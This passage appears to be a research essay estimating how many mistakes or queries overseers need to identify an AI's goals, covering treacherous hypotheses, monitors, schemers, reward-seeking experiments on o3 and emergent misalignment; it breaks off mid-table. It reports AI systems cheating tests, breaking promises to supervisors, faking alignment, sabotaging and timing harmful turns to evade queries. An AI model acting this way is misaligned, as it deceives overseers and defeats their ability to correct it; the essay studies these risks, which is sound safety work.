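Allowing the first mistake saves the most. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg and 990 floors, you have to go up one floor at a time from the bottom, which can take 990 drops. With two eggs, you can drop the first from floor 44, then 43 floors higher, then 42 higher, and so on. When it breaks, you use the second egg to test the floors above the last successful drop one at a time, starting with the lowest. This never takes more than 44 drops.

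This reduction isn't available to people who can't tolerate even one mistake. For example, if a model has one hidden trigger, a single mistake would reveal it, but a learner that must avoid that mistake has to ask about every new prompt.

Queries also can't make up for a class that lacks the right rule. Suppose even the best hypothesis is wrong on up to m inputs. Zhang and Chaudhuri proved that a learner with any fixed limit on its queries may then have to make m mistakes, even if the class contains only one hypothesis.

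### When only one kind of mistake is disastrous

Often only one kind of mistake is disastrous. False alarms are tolerable in a monitor that checks messages for dangerous features, but a missed alarm may not be. The monitor can avoid missed alarms by raising an alarm whenever a message contains a feature it hasn't yet cleared. Each false alarm then clears at least one feature, because a harmless message contains no dangerous ones.

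With 100 features, the monitor raises at most 100 false alarms. With a billion features, ten of them dangerous, an opponent can force nearly a billion false alarms by sending messages with one feature each. Winnow makes at most 582 mistakes on the same problem, but up to 290 of them could be missed alarms.

Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm that reduces false alarms by also asking questions. If a message contains a feature already known to be dangerous, the monitor raises an alarm. Otherwise, if the message has exactly one uncleared feature, the monitor asks about it, and if it has two or more, the monitor raises an alarm. It never misses a dangerous message. Each false alarm clears at least two features, so with n features the monitor raises at most n/2 false alarms. If it raises M false alarms, it asks at most n − 2M questions. With 100 features, for example, a monitor that raises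 20 false alarms asks at most 60 questions.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a cautious learner for harder conditions. It imitates a person, the demonstrator, whose choices may be partly random, and it acts in a world that never resets after an error. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every possible action. The learner, or imitator, updates their weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. In each round, it does the following:

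1. It ranks the models by weight and selects the top few. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all the models ranked at or above it, where α is a small number that the developers choose.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any selected model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

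Suppose one selected model gives 70 per cent to action A and 30 per cent to action B, and another gives 50 per cent to each. The imitator takes A 50 per cent of the time, takes B 30 per cent of the time, and asks the other 20 per cent of the time.

If the demonstrator would never take a certain action, the true model assigns it zero probability. The imitator therefore can't take that action on its own while the true model is among the selected models, even if many other models assign the action a high probability. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model stays selected in every round with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

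This guarantee requires α to be well below w. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that presented the result, described how it can fail otherwise. Suppose there are ten billion models with equal weight, and all but the true one are treacherous and turn harmful in the same round. If α is 1 in 10,000, the imitator selects only 10,000 models, and the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. The selected models then probably all agree on the harmful action, so the imitator takes it without asking. If α is less than 1 in 10 billion, the imitator selects every model and asks because they disagree.

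The price of a small α is a very high limit on queries. If q is the probability of asking in a given round, Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected sum of q³ over all rounds is at most

|A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Since this is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the total number of queries can still be infinite. Because α has to be smaller than w, the limit grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. With two actions, 50 equally weighted models and a 1 per cent risk of losing the true model, it is about 3 × 10¹⁴. If the demonstrator's choices were not random, 49 queries would be enough. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it.

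The imitator can do much better than its bound. In a toy experiment, it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. There were 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent's choices. Each run lasted 32,768 rounds, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this case would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. But none of these models was treacherous. The wrong ones gave wrong probabilities from the start, so ordinary data could refute them.

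The paper's main theorem is that if the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause some event, the imitator is unlikely to cause it too. The imitator can make rare events somewhat more likely because an action can come from the imitator itself or from the demonstrator when the imitator asks. In the example with two models, if the first is true, action B happens 36 per cent of the time instead of 30. These increases can accumulate over many rounds.

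For that reason, the theorem guarantees little about events that are merely rare. With 50 models and 1,000 rounds, its limit on the imitator's chance of causing such an event falls below 100 per cent only if the demonstrator's own chance is less than about one in 10^2,900,000. The guarantee is much stronger for disasters that the demonstrator would never cause, because the imitator can cause these only if the true model drops out of the selection.

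### Can an honest model outweigh the treacherous ones?

In the comments on the 2021 post, Michael Cohen discussed the number of queries with Paul Christiano and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy. They were mainly concerned with treacherous hypotheses, which ordinary data can't refute until they turn harmful.

Christiano described a case that works like the control panel. There are N hypotheses, one of which is true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. In every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The hypothesis that disagrees is false in all but one decision. In that decision, it is true, and all the others favour the same catastrophic action. The learner can't tell which decision this is, so it has to ask every time.

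If all hypotheses have equal weight w, the number of queries is about 1/w instead of log₂(1/w). Christiano thought that a correct model of a person probably had a weight below 2^(−10^14), so describing it would take more than 100 trillion bits. Qwen2.5-7B is about 820 times smaller than that. At a weight of 2^(−10^14), the number of queries would have about 30 trillion digits.

Christiano's example proves that no learner can guarantee a logarithmic number of queries for every class, but it doesn't show that the hypotheses in a real system would differ from the rest one at a time. Cohen expected ordinary data to quickly rule out most wrong hypotheses, leaving only the true model and the treacherous ones. The number of queries would then depend mainly on the treacherous models' weight relative to the true model's, rather than on how small w was at the start.

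Kosoy proposed a rule that makes this precise. It uses two numbers the developers would have to know: ε, an upper limit on the total weight of malign hypotheses, and δ, a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. For each yes/no question, it adds up the weight behind each answer. If one answer leads by more than ε, or if all remaining hypotheses agree, it gives that answer, and otherwise it asks.

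A lead of more than ε is safe because the malign hypotheses can't account for all of it. The same answer would have won without them. The queries fall into two stages:

- While the total remaining weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the vote is nearly tied. Each query therefore removes about half of the weight, so this stage takes about log₂(1/ε) queries.
- Once the total is down to about ε, each query might remove only one hypothesis. But each remaining hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so there are at most about ε/δ of them.

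The total number of queries is about log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001, the learner needs about 17 queries, whereas a KWIK learner with 1,000 hypotheses of weight δ could need 999.

Kosoy's rule achieves this by allowing ordinary mistakes. It assumes that an answer is safe, even if wrong, if it would have won a vote without the malign hypotheses. Kosoy found this plausible but wanted a formal justification. Another comment in the discussion warns that a series of actions can be dangerous even if a different harmless hypothesis recommended each one.

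Christiano agreed that the rule determined the number of queries for ideal learners imitating people whose choices aren't random. For random choices, he expected the number to grow like (ε/δ)², because a treacherous model could change the probabilities by small amounts. He also thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If models take a trillion bits to describe, he argued, it wouldn't be surprising if the intended model took 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion. At a billion queries a second, 2¹⁰⁰ queries would take 40 trillion years. In practice, the system might have to make a query for every important decision.

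Cohen objected that a single treacherous model requires only one query, no matter how much more weight it has than the truth. Christiano replied that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there are probably about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models that are also shorter, because the spare bits can specify variations. The variations require separate queries only if they turn harmful in different rounds, but the spare bits could specify the round.

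Cohen expected the honest model to be simpler than any treacherous one. A treacherous model has to compute the right answer and also determine when to give a different one, so the part that computes the right answer should be a simpler model on its own. If so, every treacherous model has less weight than the truth, and Kosoy's rule would discard them all if δ were set exactly at the truth's weight. But if developers set δ 20 bits too low, about a million treacherous models could remain.

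Christiano answered that part of a program can take more bits to describe than the whole. For example, a program that calculates a million digits of π can be much shorter than a list of those digits. Similarly, a model of a planner that works out how a person would behave might be shorter than a direct model of the person. Cohen could respond that the planner's reasoning would itself make a good honest model, but Christiano thought this was the hard part to establish. If it always worked, developers could use the simplest model and wouldn't need to ask for help.

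Neither side has proved its claim about the ratio. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) rejects the general argument that a model containing a planner must be more complex than one that directly models the world, because nobody knows how to prove it. Christiano's figure of 100 bits is also only a guess.

The uncertainty is a bigger problem for people who want to rely on the method, because the margin for error is tiny. If developers can answer 150,000 queries, the number of preference pairs used for Qwen2.5, ε/δ can be at most about 2¹⁷. The method would fail if the shortest treacherous models were 18 bits shorter than the honest one and had enough variations. Nobody can currently estimate the length of a trillion-bit description to within 18 bits.

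Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether treacherous models would turn harmful at different times. If a million of them turn harmful in the same round, one query refutes them all. Cohen argued that a selfish planner, as represented by such a model, would have no reason to act at a worse moment just to use up the overseers' queries for the benefit of others. Christiano replied that the moments when many models turn harmful would be the worst to choose, because the overseers would be most likely to query then. Even if Cohen is right, the worst case is less likely but still possible, since a class can contain models that turn harmful at different times for any reason.

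A practical version of the method might train several networks from different random starting points and ask whenever they disagree. But networks trained on the same data in the same way may all make the same error, and then the method would not ask. Cohen accepted this objection and said the result applied only to ideal learners that weigh every hypothesis.

### Later work on acting cautiously

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same kind of caution to individual actions. They consider a set of different theories of the world, one of which is true. If all the theories fit the evidence equally well, the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is at least as high as the true probability. A system can therefore block any action for which this highest estimate is above some limit.

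When some theories are more plausible than others, Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's current weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and use the theory with the highest product. Suppose three theories have weights of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1, 50 and 100 per cent. The products are 0.09, 4.5 and 1 per cent, so the system uses the second theory and treats the risk as 50 per cent, rather than the weighted average of 5.6 per cent.

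The estimate is at least as high as the true risk whenever the true theory has the most weight. The chosen theory has the highest product of weight and predicted probability of harm, so if its weight is no higher than the true theory's, the probability of harm it predicts can't be lower. The true theory will eventually have the most weight if it has some prior weight and the observations are independent samples from one unchanging source. Without independent samples, the paper's guarantees hold only with a certain probability, and raising that probability makes the estimates more cautious. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* reports that simulations on toy problems were consistent with its theoretical results.

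A long list of hypotheses is still a problem for the method. On the control panel with 50 switches, each theory has a weight of 2 per cent and predicts that a different switch will certainly cause disaster. The system would therefore block all 50 switches. Blocking them doesn't reveal which one is dangerous, so the system would keep blocking them all until someone provided the answers or other evidence.

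Plaut and colleagues add the assumption that an action that is right in one situation is usually right in similar ones. Their learner starts with a known class of rules for choosing actions and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that the share of rounds in which it asks for help and its average loss per round compared with the mentor both fall towards zero, even with infinitely many possible situations.

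However, similarity is a weak guide when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. If it takes n numbers, their bound on the learner's total loss over T rounds grows like T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million rounds is about 32,000 when n is 1, 534,000 when n is 10, and 993,000 when n is 1,000. Language models represent each token with thousands of numbers, so the bound would be almost vacuous unless a much shorter description captured the relevant similarities.

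### A short list matters much more

The table compares the cost of finding the target by making mistakes with the cost of finding it by asking.

| Number of hypotheses | Mistakes with the halving algorithm, at most | Queries with no mistakes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 999 |
| 1 million | 19 | 999,999 |
| 2²⁰⁸ (every 208-bit update) | 208 | 4 × 10⁶² |
| 2^(122 billion) (every setting of Qwen2.5-7B) | 122 billion | A number with 37 billion digits |

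If each answer takes a minute, a person can answer 49 queries in under an hour, but 999,999 would take almost two years without a break. Shortening a list from a million hypotheses to 50 avoids only 14 mistakes for a learner that is allowed to make them, but up to 999,950 queries for a learner that isn't.

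## Can the plausible goals be put in a small class?

The plausible goals can probably be put in a small enough class if the aim is a mistake bound in the hundreds instead of the billions. A list of 10¹⁰⁰ goals, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, gives a bound of log₂(10¹⁰⁰) ≈ 332 mistakes. A list a thousand times longer gives 342. Length is therefore no obstacle by itself, unless overseers can't tolerate any mistakes, in which case even the first list could require 10¹⁰⁰ − 1 queries. It is harder to decide which goals belong on the list and how much weight each deserves. Researchers who have drawn up such lists agree fairly well on the categories, but much less on the weights.

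### How many bits does a written goal take?

Any goal that fits in a sentence has a low mistake bound. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, since readers can guess much of what comes next. At one bit per character, the instruction "Help the user, never deceive anyone, and accept correction from the people responsible for you" takes about 95 bits. A learner that halves a goal's starting weight for each bit in its description makes at most 95 mistakes if that sentence describes the target.

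A sentence can serve as a hypothesis only if something turns it into answers. One way is to give the sentence to a fixed language model as an instruction and use the model's replies. Each sentence then defines a complete rule, but a full vote among sentences of this length would take about 4 × 10²⁸ copies of the model. To predict an AI this way, overseers would also need a fixed model with abilities and beliefs similar to the AI's.

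Some developers publish much longer descriptions, known as constitutions or model specs. A description of 25,000 words, roughly the length of the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, would take 150,000 bits at six characters per word, including spaces, and one bit per character. The bound would then be vacuous for the 150,000 preference pairs used to train Qwen2.5. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, imagines a specification of a thousand pages, which would take 3 million bits at 500 words per page.

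But developers can give a model a known text directly, so that it has to learn through mistakes only what the text leaves open. Overseers know the text too, so "the AI follows its published constitution" can be a single entry on their list. If they give that entry a quarter of the weight and it is true, they make at most two mistakes, however long the constitution is.

### Four lists of possible goals

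The alignment researcher Ajeya Cotra describes three types of model that would all seem to perform well in training. A saint has exactly the goals people want it to have. A sycophant seeks short-term approval, even when this does harm in the long run. A schemer performs well because this will give it more opportunities to pursue its own goals later.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming describes four main classes of model. Training saints pursue whatever the training process rewards. Reward-on-the-episode seekers pursue the reward itself. Misgeneralised non-training-gamers pursue some other goal that happens to produce good results in training, without trying to earn reward. Schemers earn reward in order to gain power later.

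Kokotajlo wrote a longer list for *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. It covers an imagined AI that can do the work of a research engineer, and has six entries:

- the goals in the developers' written specification;
- what the developers actually intended, even where the specification differs;
- an unintended version of either, such as a loose reading of "be honest";
- reward, or a high score on whatever training measures;
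- proxies, which went along with reward in training, including generally useful things such as knowledge and power;
- anything else, such as science-fiction stereotypes about AI or conclusions from the AI's own moral reasoning.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris derive their list from a causal diagram. Training strengthens the parts of an AI that led to highly rewarded behaviour, so a motivation gains influence if acting on it earns reward. They identify three kinds of motivation that can earn as much reward as possible. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely tied to being selected by training. Schemers want something they can achieve only if training selects them, such as a world with more paperclips decades from now. Kludges are bundles of narrower motivations, each useful in some training situations. The motivations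 developers intend usually earn slightly less reward, because imperfect grading sometimes rewards other behaviour, such as making code pass a faulty test.

| What the AI wants | Cotra | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Mallen and Shlegeris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What its developers want | Saint | Training saint | Written specification, developers' intentions | Intended motivations |
| Reward or approval | Sycophant | Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward | Fitness-seeker |
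| Things that went along with reward | – | Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | Proxies, unintended versions | Kludge |
| Something else, with good behaviour as a means to it | Schemer | Schemer | – | Schemer |

The rows match only roughly. Carlsmith's training saint may pursue a badly chosen reward, whereas Cotra's saint has the right goals by definition. Kokotajlo's list has no separate entry for scheming because it sorts AIs by their goals, and scheming is a way to achieve a goal. An AI with a proxy goal or a goal from his last category could scheme.

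### What are the weights based on?

Cotra argues that training could produce any of the three types. Carlsmith weighs arguments about how many goals would lead to scheming, how simple those goals are and how much extra reasoning a schemer needs. His summary, *New report*, calls scheming a "worryingly plausible" outcome of ordinary training methods. He puts its probability at about 25 per cent for AIs that have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme.

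Mallen and Shlegeris consider how strongly training selects for a motivation and everything else that makes it more or less likely, which they call its implicit prior. They combine the two much as Bayesian updating combines evidence with a prior, but without assigning numbers to either. The implicit prior includes, for example, habits from pretraining, which favour behaviour that resembles human text, and limits on computation, which favour motivations that need little reasoning.

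Three of the *AI 2027* forecasters estimated the probability that each category would feature prominently in a true account of the imagined AI's goals.

| Category | Kokotajlo | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of these | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies | 50% | 80% | 50% |
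| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |

These figures are judgements, and Kokotajlo describes the forecasters as extremely uncertain. They add up to about 250 per cent because an AI can have several goals. Dividing each column by its total gives rough prior weights. The weight on reward is then 19 per cent for Kokotajlo, 2 per cent for Larsen and 8 per cent for Lifland, which give bounds of two, five and three mistakes. A tenfold disagreement about a probability changes the bound by only about three mistakes.

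Overseers who can tolerate mistakes don't need very accurate weights, but they do need to give the true goal some weight. The "other" category makes that difficult. It has between 50 and 90 per cent in the table, but it can't be counted in the vote because it doesn't predict any particular action.

### From categories to complete hypotheses

Most of the other categories are also too broad to yield a vote. "The AI is a schemer" doesn't specify what the AI wants or when it will act. We have to add those details to turn the category into a hypothesis, and each one takes more bits. If scheming has a weight of 1/4, the category takes 2 bits. At one bit per character, a 95-character final goal adds 95 bits, and a 100-character description of when the AI will turn harmful adds another 100. The bound for that schemer is 197 mistakes.

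Allowing mixed goals adds little to the mistake bound. There are 63 ways to choose one or more of Kokotajlo's six categories, which gives a bound of five mistakes. An AI might also have different goals in different situations. In Kokotajlo's example, an AI pursues reward in 95 per cent of cases but obeys its specification when the specification is explicit. All three forecasters gave this kind of switching a probability of at least 80 per cent. There are 30 ways to choose one category for ordinary cases and a different one for exceptions. With a 100-character description of the exceptions, the bound is 104 mistakes.

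The scenario *AI 2027* needed one definite goal for its fictional AI, which values generally useful things, such as power, for their own sake. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that any specific choice was unlikely to be right, and recalled giving this one a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. As a prior weight, that is high enough to give a bound of only two or three mistakes.

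Overseers may not need to identify the exact goal either. Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers with very different final goals to behave similarly, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. Hypotheses that predict the same actions can't cause separate mistakes, so a thousand schemers who would all seize the same opportunity count as one hypothesis until after they have seized it, and telling them apart may no longer matter then.

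### Counting goals or weighing them

The best-known argument that scheming is likely starts from the number of goals that could lead to it. Carlsmith writes that "a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming" (abstract quoted by the podcast Hear This Idea, 2024). An AI with almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or gaining knowledge, has a reason to do well in training, because that helps it gain power. Few goals match what the developers want. If training selects a goal from all those that lead to good performance, the result will probably be a schemer.

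In the general form set out in *Counting arguments in AI safety*, there are many more X's than Y's, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The argument is only as strong as the assumption that no such reason exists.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject that assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They compare scheming with overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so by the same reasoning, neural networks should never work. They do work on simple targets because they strongly favour simple functions, as experiments by Mingard, Rees and colleagues showed.

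Defenders of the counting argument reply that it doesn't need equal weights. Carlsmith also gives a looser version, in which the sheer variety of schemers' goals is a reason to take scheming seriously unless something specific counts against it. Defenders also reply that overfitting was a real problem until researchers found methods that avoid it. The success of those methods doesn't show that the earlier worry was mistaken, and nobody has yet done the equivalent work for scheming.

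A small experiment with mazes shows why the number of goals settles so little. Kokotajlo describes a network that researchers trained to find a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right of the maze. At least three goals fit this training equally well:

- get the cheese;
- go to the top right, then get the cheese;
- get the cheese if it is in the top right, and otherwise avoid it.

Counting the goals would give each a third of the weight. But when the researchers moved the cheese, the network went past it towards the top right corner. Something about the network or its training favoured that goal, and researchers can't yet reliably predict such preferences.

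Description lengths let us weigh a whole group of goals at once. Suppose it takes s bits to describe how to scheme for a goal, and another n bits to describe the goal itself. There are 2ⁿ goals of this length, and each schemer has a weight of 2^(−s − n). Their total weight is

2ⁿ × 2^(−s − n) = 2^(−s).

The number of goals cancels out. Having more possible goals means that each one takes more bits to specify and so gets less weight.

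The schemers' relative weight depends on how s compares with the length of the intended goal. If scheming takes 20 bits, the schemers together have 1,024 times the weight of an intended goal that takes 30 bits, but only 1/1,024 the weight of one that takes 10. Nobody has measured either length in a neural network, which is why a commenter on the post by Mallen and Shlegeris objects that counting arguments are invalid unless they rest on a discussion of the network's prior.

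Mallen and Shlegeris treat the variety of goals as one consideration among several. Schemers have to work out that earning reward serves their goals, so a preference for short computations counts against them. An AI that has only ever needed to earn reward might also lose its original goal over time and end up wanting only the reward.

The dispute matters much less for the number of mistakes than for the number of queries. If schemers outweigh the intended goal by 1,024 to one, correcting for this takes about ten extra mistakes. Under Kosoy's rule, where the learner asks for help whenever malign hypotheses could have decided the vote, the same ratio could require about a thousand queries.

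### Does training produce reward-seekers?

Experiments can test which types training favours. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for models that act on what they believe their grader rewards. This is hard to observe, because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs:

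1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, according to which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developers or users prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each behaviour occurred.

The two copies differ by 100 percentage points in the grader's favour if a model always follows its grader, and by 100 points the other way if it always follows the other party.

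The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

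Tests of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' preference for the grader's style rose during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed little. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party each time.

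Training gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to cheat on its tests also had a large effect, raising the average gap on one coding preference from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had also learned to cheat.

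These results suggest that reward-seeking deserves substantial weight for models trained this way. They don't narrow the lists to one entry, because the test can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from a schemer that seeks it as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, since a model might seek reward when it writes code but not when it chats.

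The effect did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Teun van der Weij and colleagues are developing a theory of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), expresses the pressures on a trait as measurable quantities. They checked it on several training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

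As a simplified example, suppose there are ten training environments, each with its own narrow trick, while reward-seeking works in all ten. Each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment. After 30 rounds, three in each environment, each trick has 8 times its original weight, and reward-seeking has about a billion times its original weight. Reward-seeking overtakes the tricks even if it starts with a millionth of each trick's weight. If all 30 rounds took place in one environment, that environment's trick would grow as fast as reward-seeking, which would still have a millionth of the trick's weight.

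*Physics of RL* reports the same tendency in a mathematical toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. The relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking has no special advantage over other simple motivations that training selects just as strongly. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an AI that seeks influence over its own future behaviour. Developers could tell it apart from a reward-seeker by offering a high reward for something harmful. The reward-seeker would take the offer, but the influence-seeker would refuse because accepting might lead the developers to retrain it. Such tests also change which motivations survive, since developers are less likely to release a model that fails them.

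### Emergent misalignment and personas

Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can also give a model a broad character. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should rule over humans.

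Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced emergent misalignment with a small change, a single rank-1 update to one weight matrix. Such an update takes about 303,000 bits for a matrix of the size that Xue and Mirzasoleiman changed, which is a sixteenth of the size of their update for refusing harmful requests. Neither team was looking for the shortest possible description, though.

Emergent misalignment is evidence about prior weights because the training examples fit at least two hypotheses: the model writes insecure code but is otherwise normal, or it is malicious in general. If training did not favor broad personas, there would be little reason for the effect to reach unrelated questions. One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, and later training fixes one in place. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's goals might then come from common stereotypes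 about AIs. A persona already learned in pretraining takes few bits to specify, perhaps 100 for a 100-character description.

However, the character needn't be the same everywhere. Anthropic researchers taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks from the company's real training process. It learned to cheat, and also attempted sabotage and pretended to be aligned. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but not in all other settings. Mallen and Shlegeris cite this model as an example of a motivation that depends on context, which fits a kludge better than a single consistent persona.

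Cheating does not always lead to broader misbehaviour either. Commenters on *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a post about one counterexample, offer two explanations. Safety training during the same process might separate cheating from malice. Or newer pretraining text may contain many descriptions of coding assistants that cheat but are otherwise harmless, so a model that learns to cheat has a milder character to imitate. If the second explanation is right, the weights will shift as people write more about AI.

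Chance also affects what a model learns. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows how the strategies a model happens to try first can determine what it learns, because early success with a strategy leads the model to use it more. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a two-billion-parameter Qwen model choose the rewards for its own answers to questions about itself and about moral dilemmas. All 60 runs began from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but each ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and another praised its own answers to get a higher score.

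If there were only 600 equally likely personas, the 60 runs would have had about a 5 per cent chance of all differing, so there are probably more. But 600 personas would add only nine mistakes to the bound, and a million would add only 19. The experiment is therefore a problem for predicting a model's persona in advance, but not for a learner that can tolerate a few dozen mistakes. It also removed the outside grader, which would make some personas more likely than others in normal training.

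A short name for a persona may not capture everything that affects the model's actions. *From personas to intentions* warns that most work on personas describes behaviour in ordinary situations, where several motivations would lead to the same actions. Some motivations might also be impossible to describe in natural language, and the estimate of one bit per character wouldn't apply to those.

### How long is a description of human values?

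On the behaviour reading, the class has to contain what people want rather than what an AI may already want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on AI risk, has long argued that human values are too complex for any short formula to capture. He also argues that they are fragile, so that leaving out a single part could ruin the result. For example, an AI that pursued everything people value except novelty might give them one excellent experience over and over.

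If human values are complex in Yudkowsky's sense, a description of them written from scratch could be enormous. But the description length that matters depends on what the learner already knows. Suppose a full description takes ten billion bits, but a pretrained model has already learned nearly all of that information from human writing. A short phrase such as "what these people would approve of if they understood the consequences" might then be enough to pick out the right behaviour, so specifying the values to that model could take only a few hundred bits.

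Yudkowsky's side can reply that understanding values is different from adopting them. Kokotajlo makes the same distinction, and expects an AI to understand human intentions at least as well as a person does, but not necessarily to adopt them as goals. In a code based on the model's own concepts, "what the developers intend" may be short, but "what the grader rewards" is short too. The two goals agree on most training examples, so training may lead to either goal. A mistake can distinguish them only on an example where they disagree and someone supplies the intended answer.

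The two sides also disagree about how strange an AI's goals are likely to be. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that training like today's will produce AIs with preferences very different from human ones, and support this with an analogy to evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they offer no testable theory and little evidence. The analogy is also hard to interpret. Kokotajlo notes that people mostly don't pursue either genetic fitness or the brain's own reward signals, which suggests that AIs may not pursue reward. But people care about things that went along with those rewards, such as reputation and honesty, and developers want AIs to care about some of these too.

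Even if a model adopts the intended text, that text can be read in several ways. For a rule such as "always be honest", Kokotajlo asks whether white lies are allowed, whether an AI may lie to prevent imminent harm, whether it may lie for some more distant good, and whether a true but misleading statement counts as a lie. Four yes/no questions give 16 versions of the rule, and the halving algorithm finds the right one with at most four mistakes. A constitution with 100 such rules would have 400 open questions and a bound of 400 mistakes. This is far lower than the bound of 150,000 from the length of the text, and low enough to be meaningful given how many corrections developers can supply.

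The low figure assumes that each answer settles a whole group of cases. This may be optimistic, judging by law. Legal codes are longer than any model specification and have been revised for centuries, but as Kokotajlo points out, new cases keep arising on which judges disagree in good faith. If each new case needs its own ruling, the number of open questions grows with the number of cases, as it does for a list of unrelated exceptions. Developers may also disagree about the right ruling, in which case there is no single target to find.

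The target can change over time too. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI writes its model spec for the next three months at most, and that Anthropic expects to make important changes to its constitution. A learner may already have discarded the revised target, in which case it has to restore some hypotheses and restart its mistake count. If developers give the model the revised text, it needs to relearn only the questions that the revision reopens. But if they rely on examples alone, a 500-word change could cause up to 3,000 mistakes, at one bit per character.

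## Would the truth be on the list, and would mistakes reveal it?

A list of possible goals may well contain the right category, but a category doesn't predict what an AI will do. Turning categories into full predictions raises the mistake bound from two to 34 in the example below, which is still low. The more serious risk is that the predictions leave out something important, because then the bound guarantees nothing. In one large set of tests, automated auditors that had to think of the hidden behaviour themselves usually failed, although the tests used only 14 behaviours. Mistakes also can't distinguish two goals until the goals lead to different actions.

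### What "seeks reward" leaves open

Suppose overseers want to predict whether a coding assistant will do each task honestly or cheat, for example by altering the tests that check its work. They can't predict this from "it seeks reward" alone and have to add at least four details.

| Detail | Options | Number of options | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as reward | Passing the tests, pleasing a human reviewer, pleasing an AI grader, or avoiding retraining | 4 | 2 |
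| Planning horizon | The current reply, the current task, a day's tasks, or all future training | 4 | 2 |
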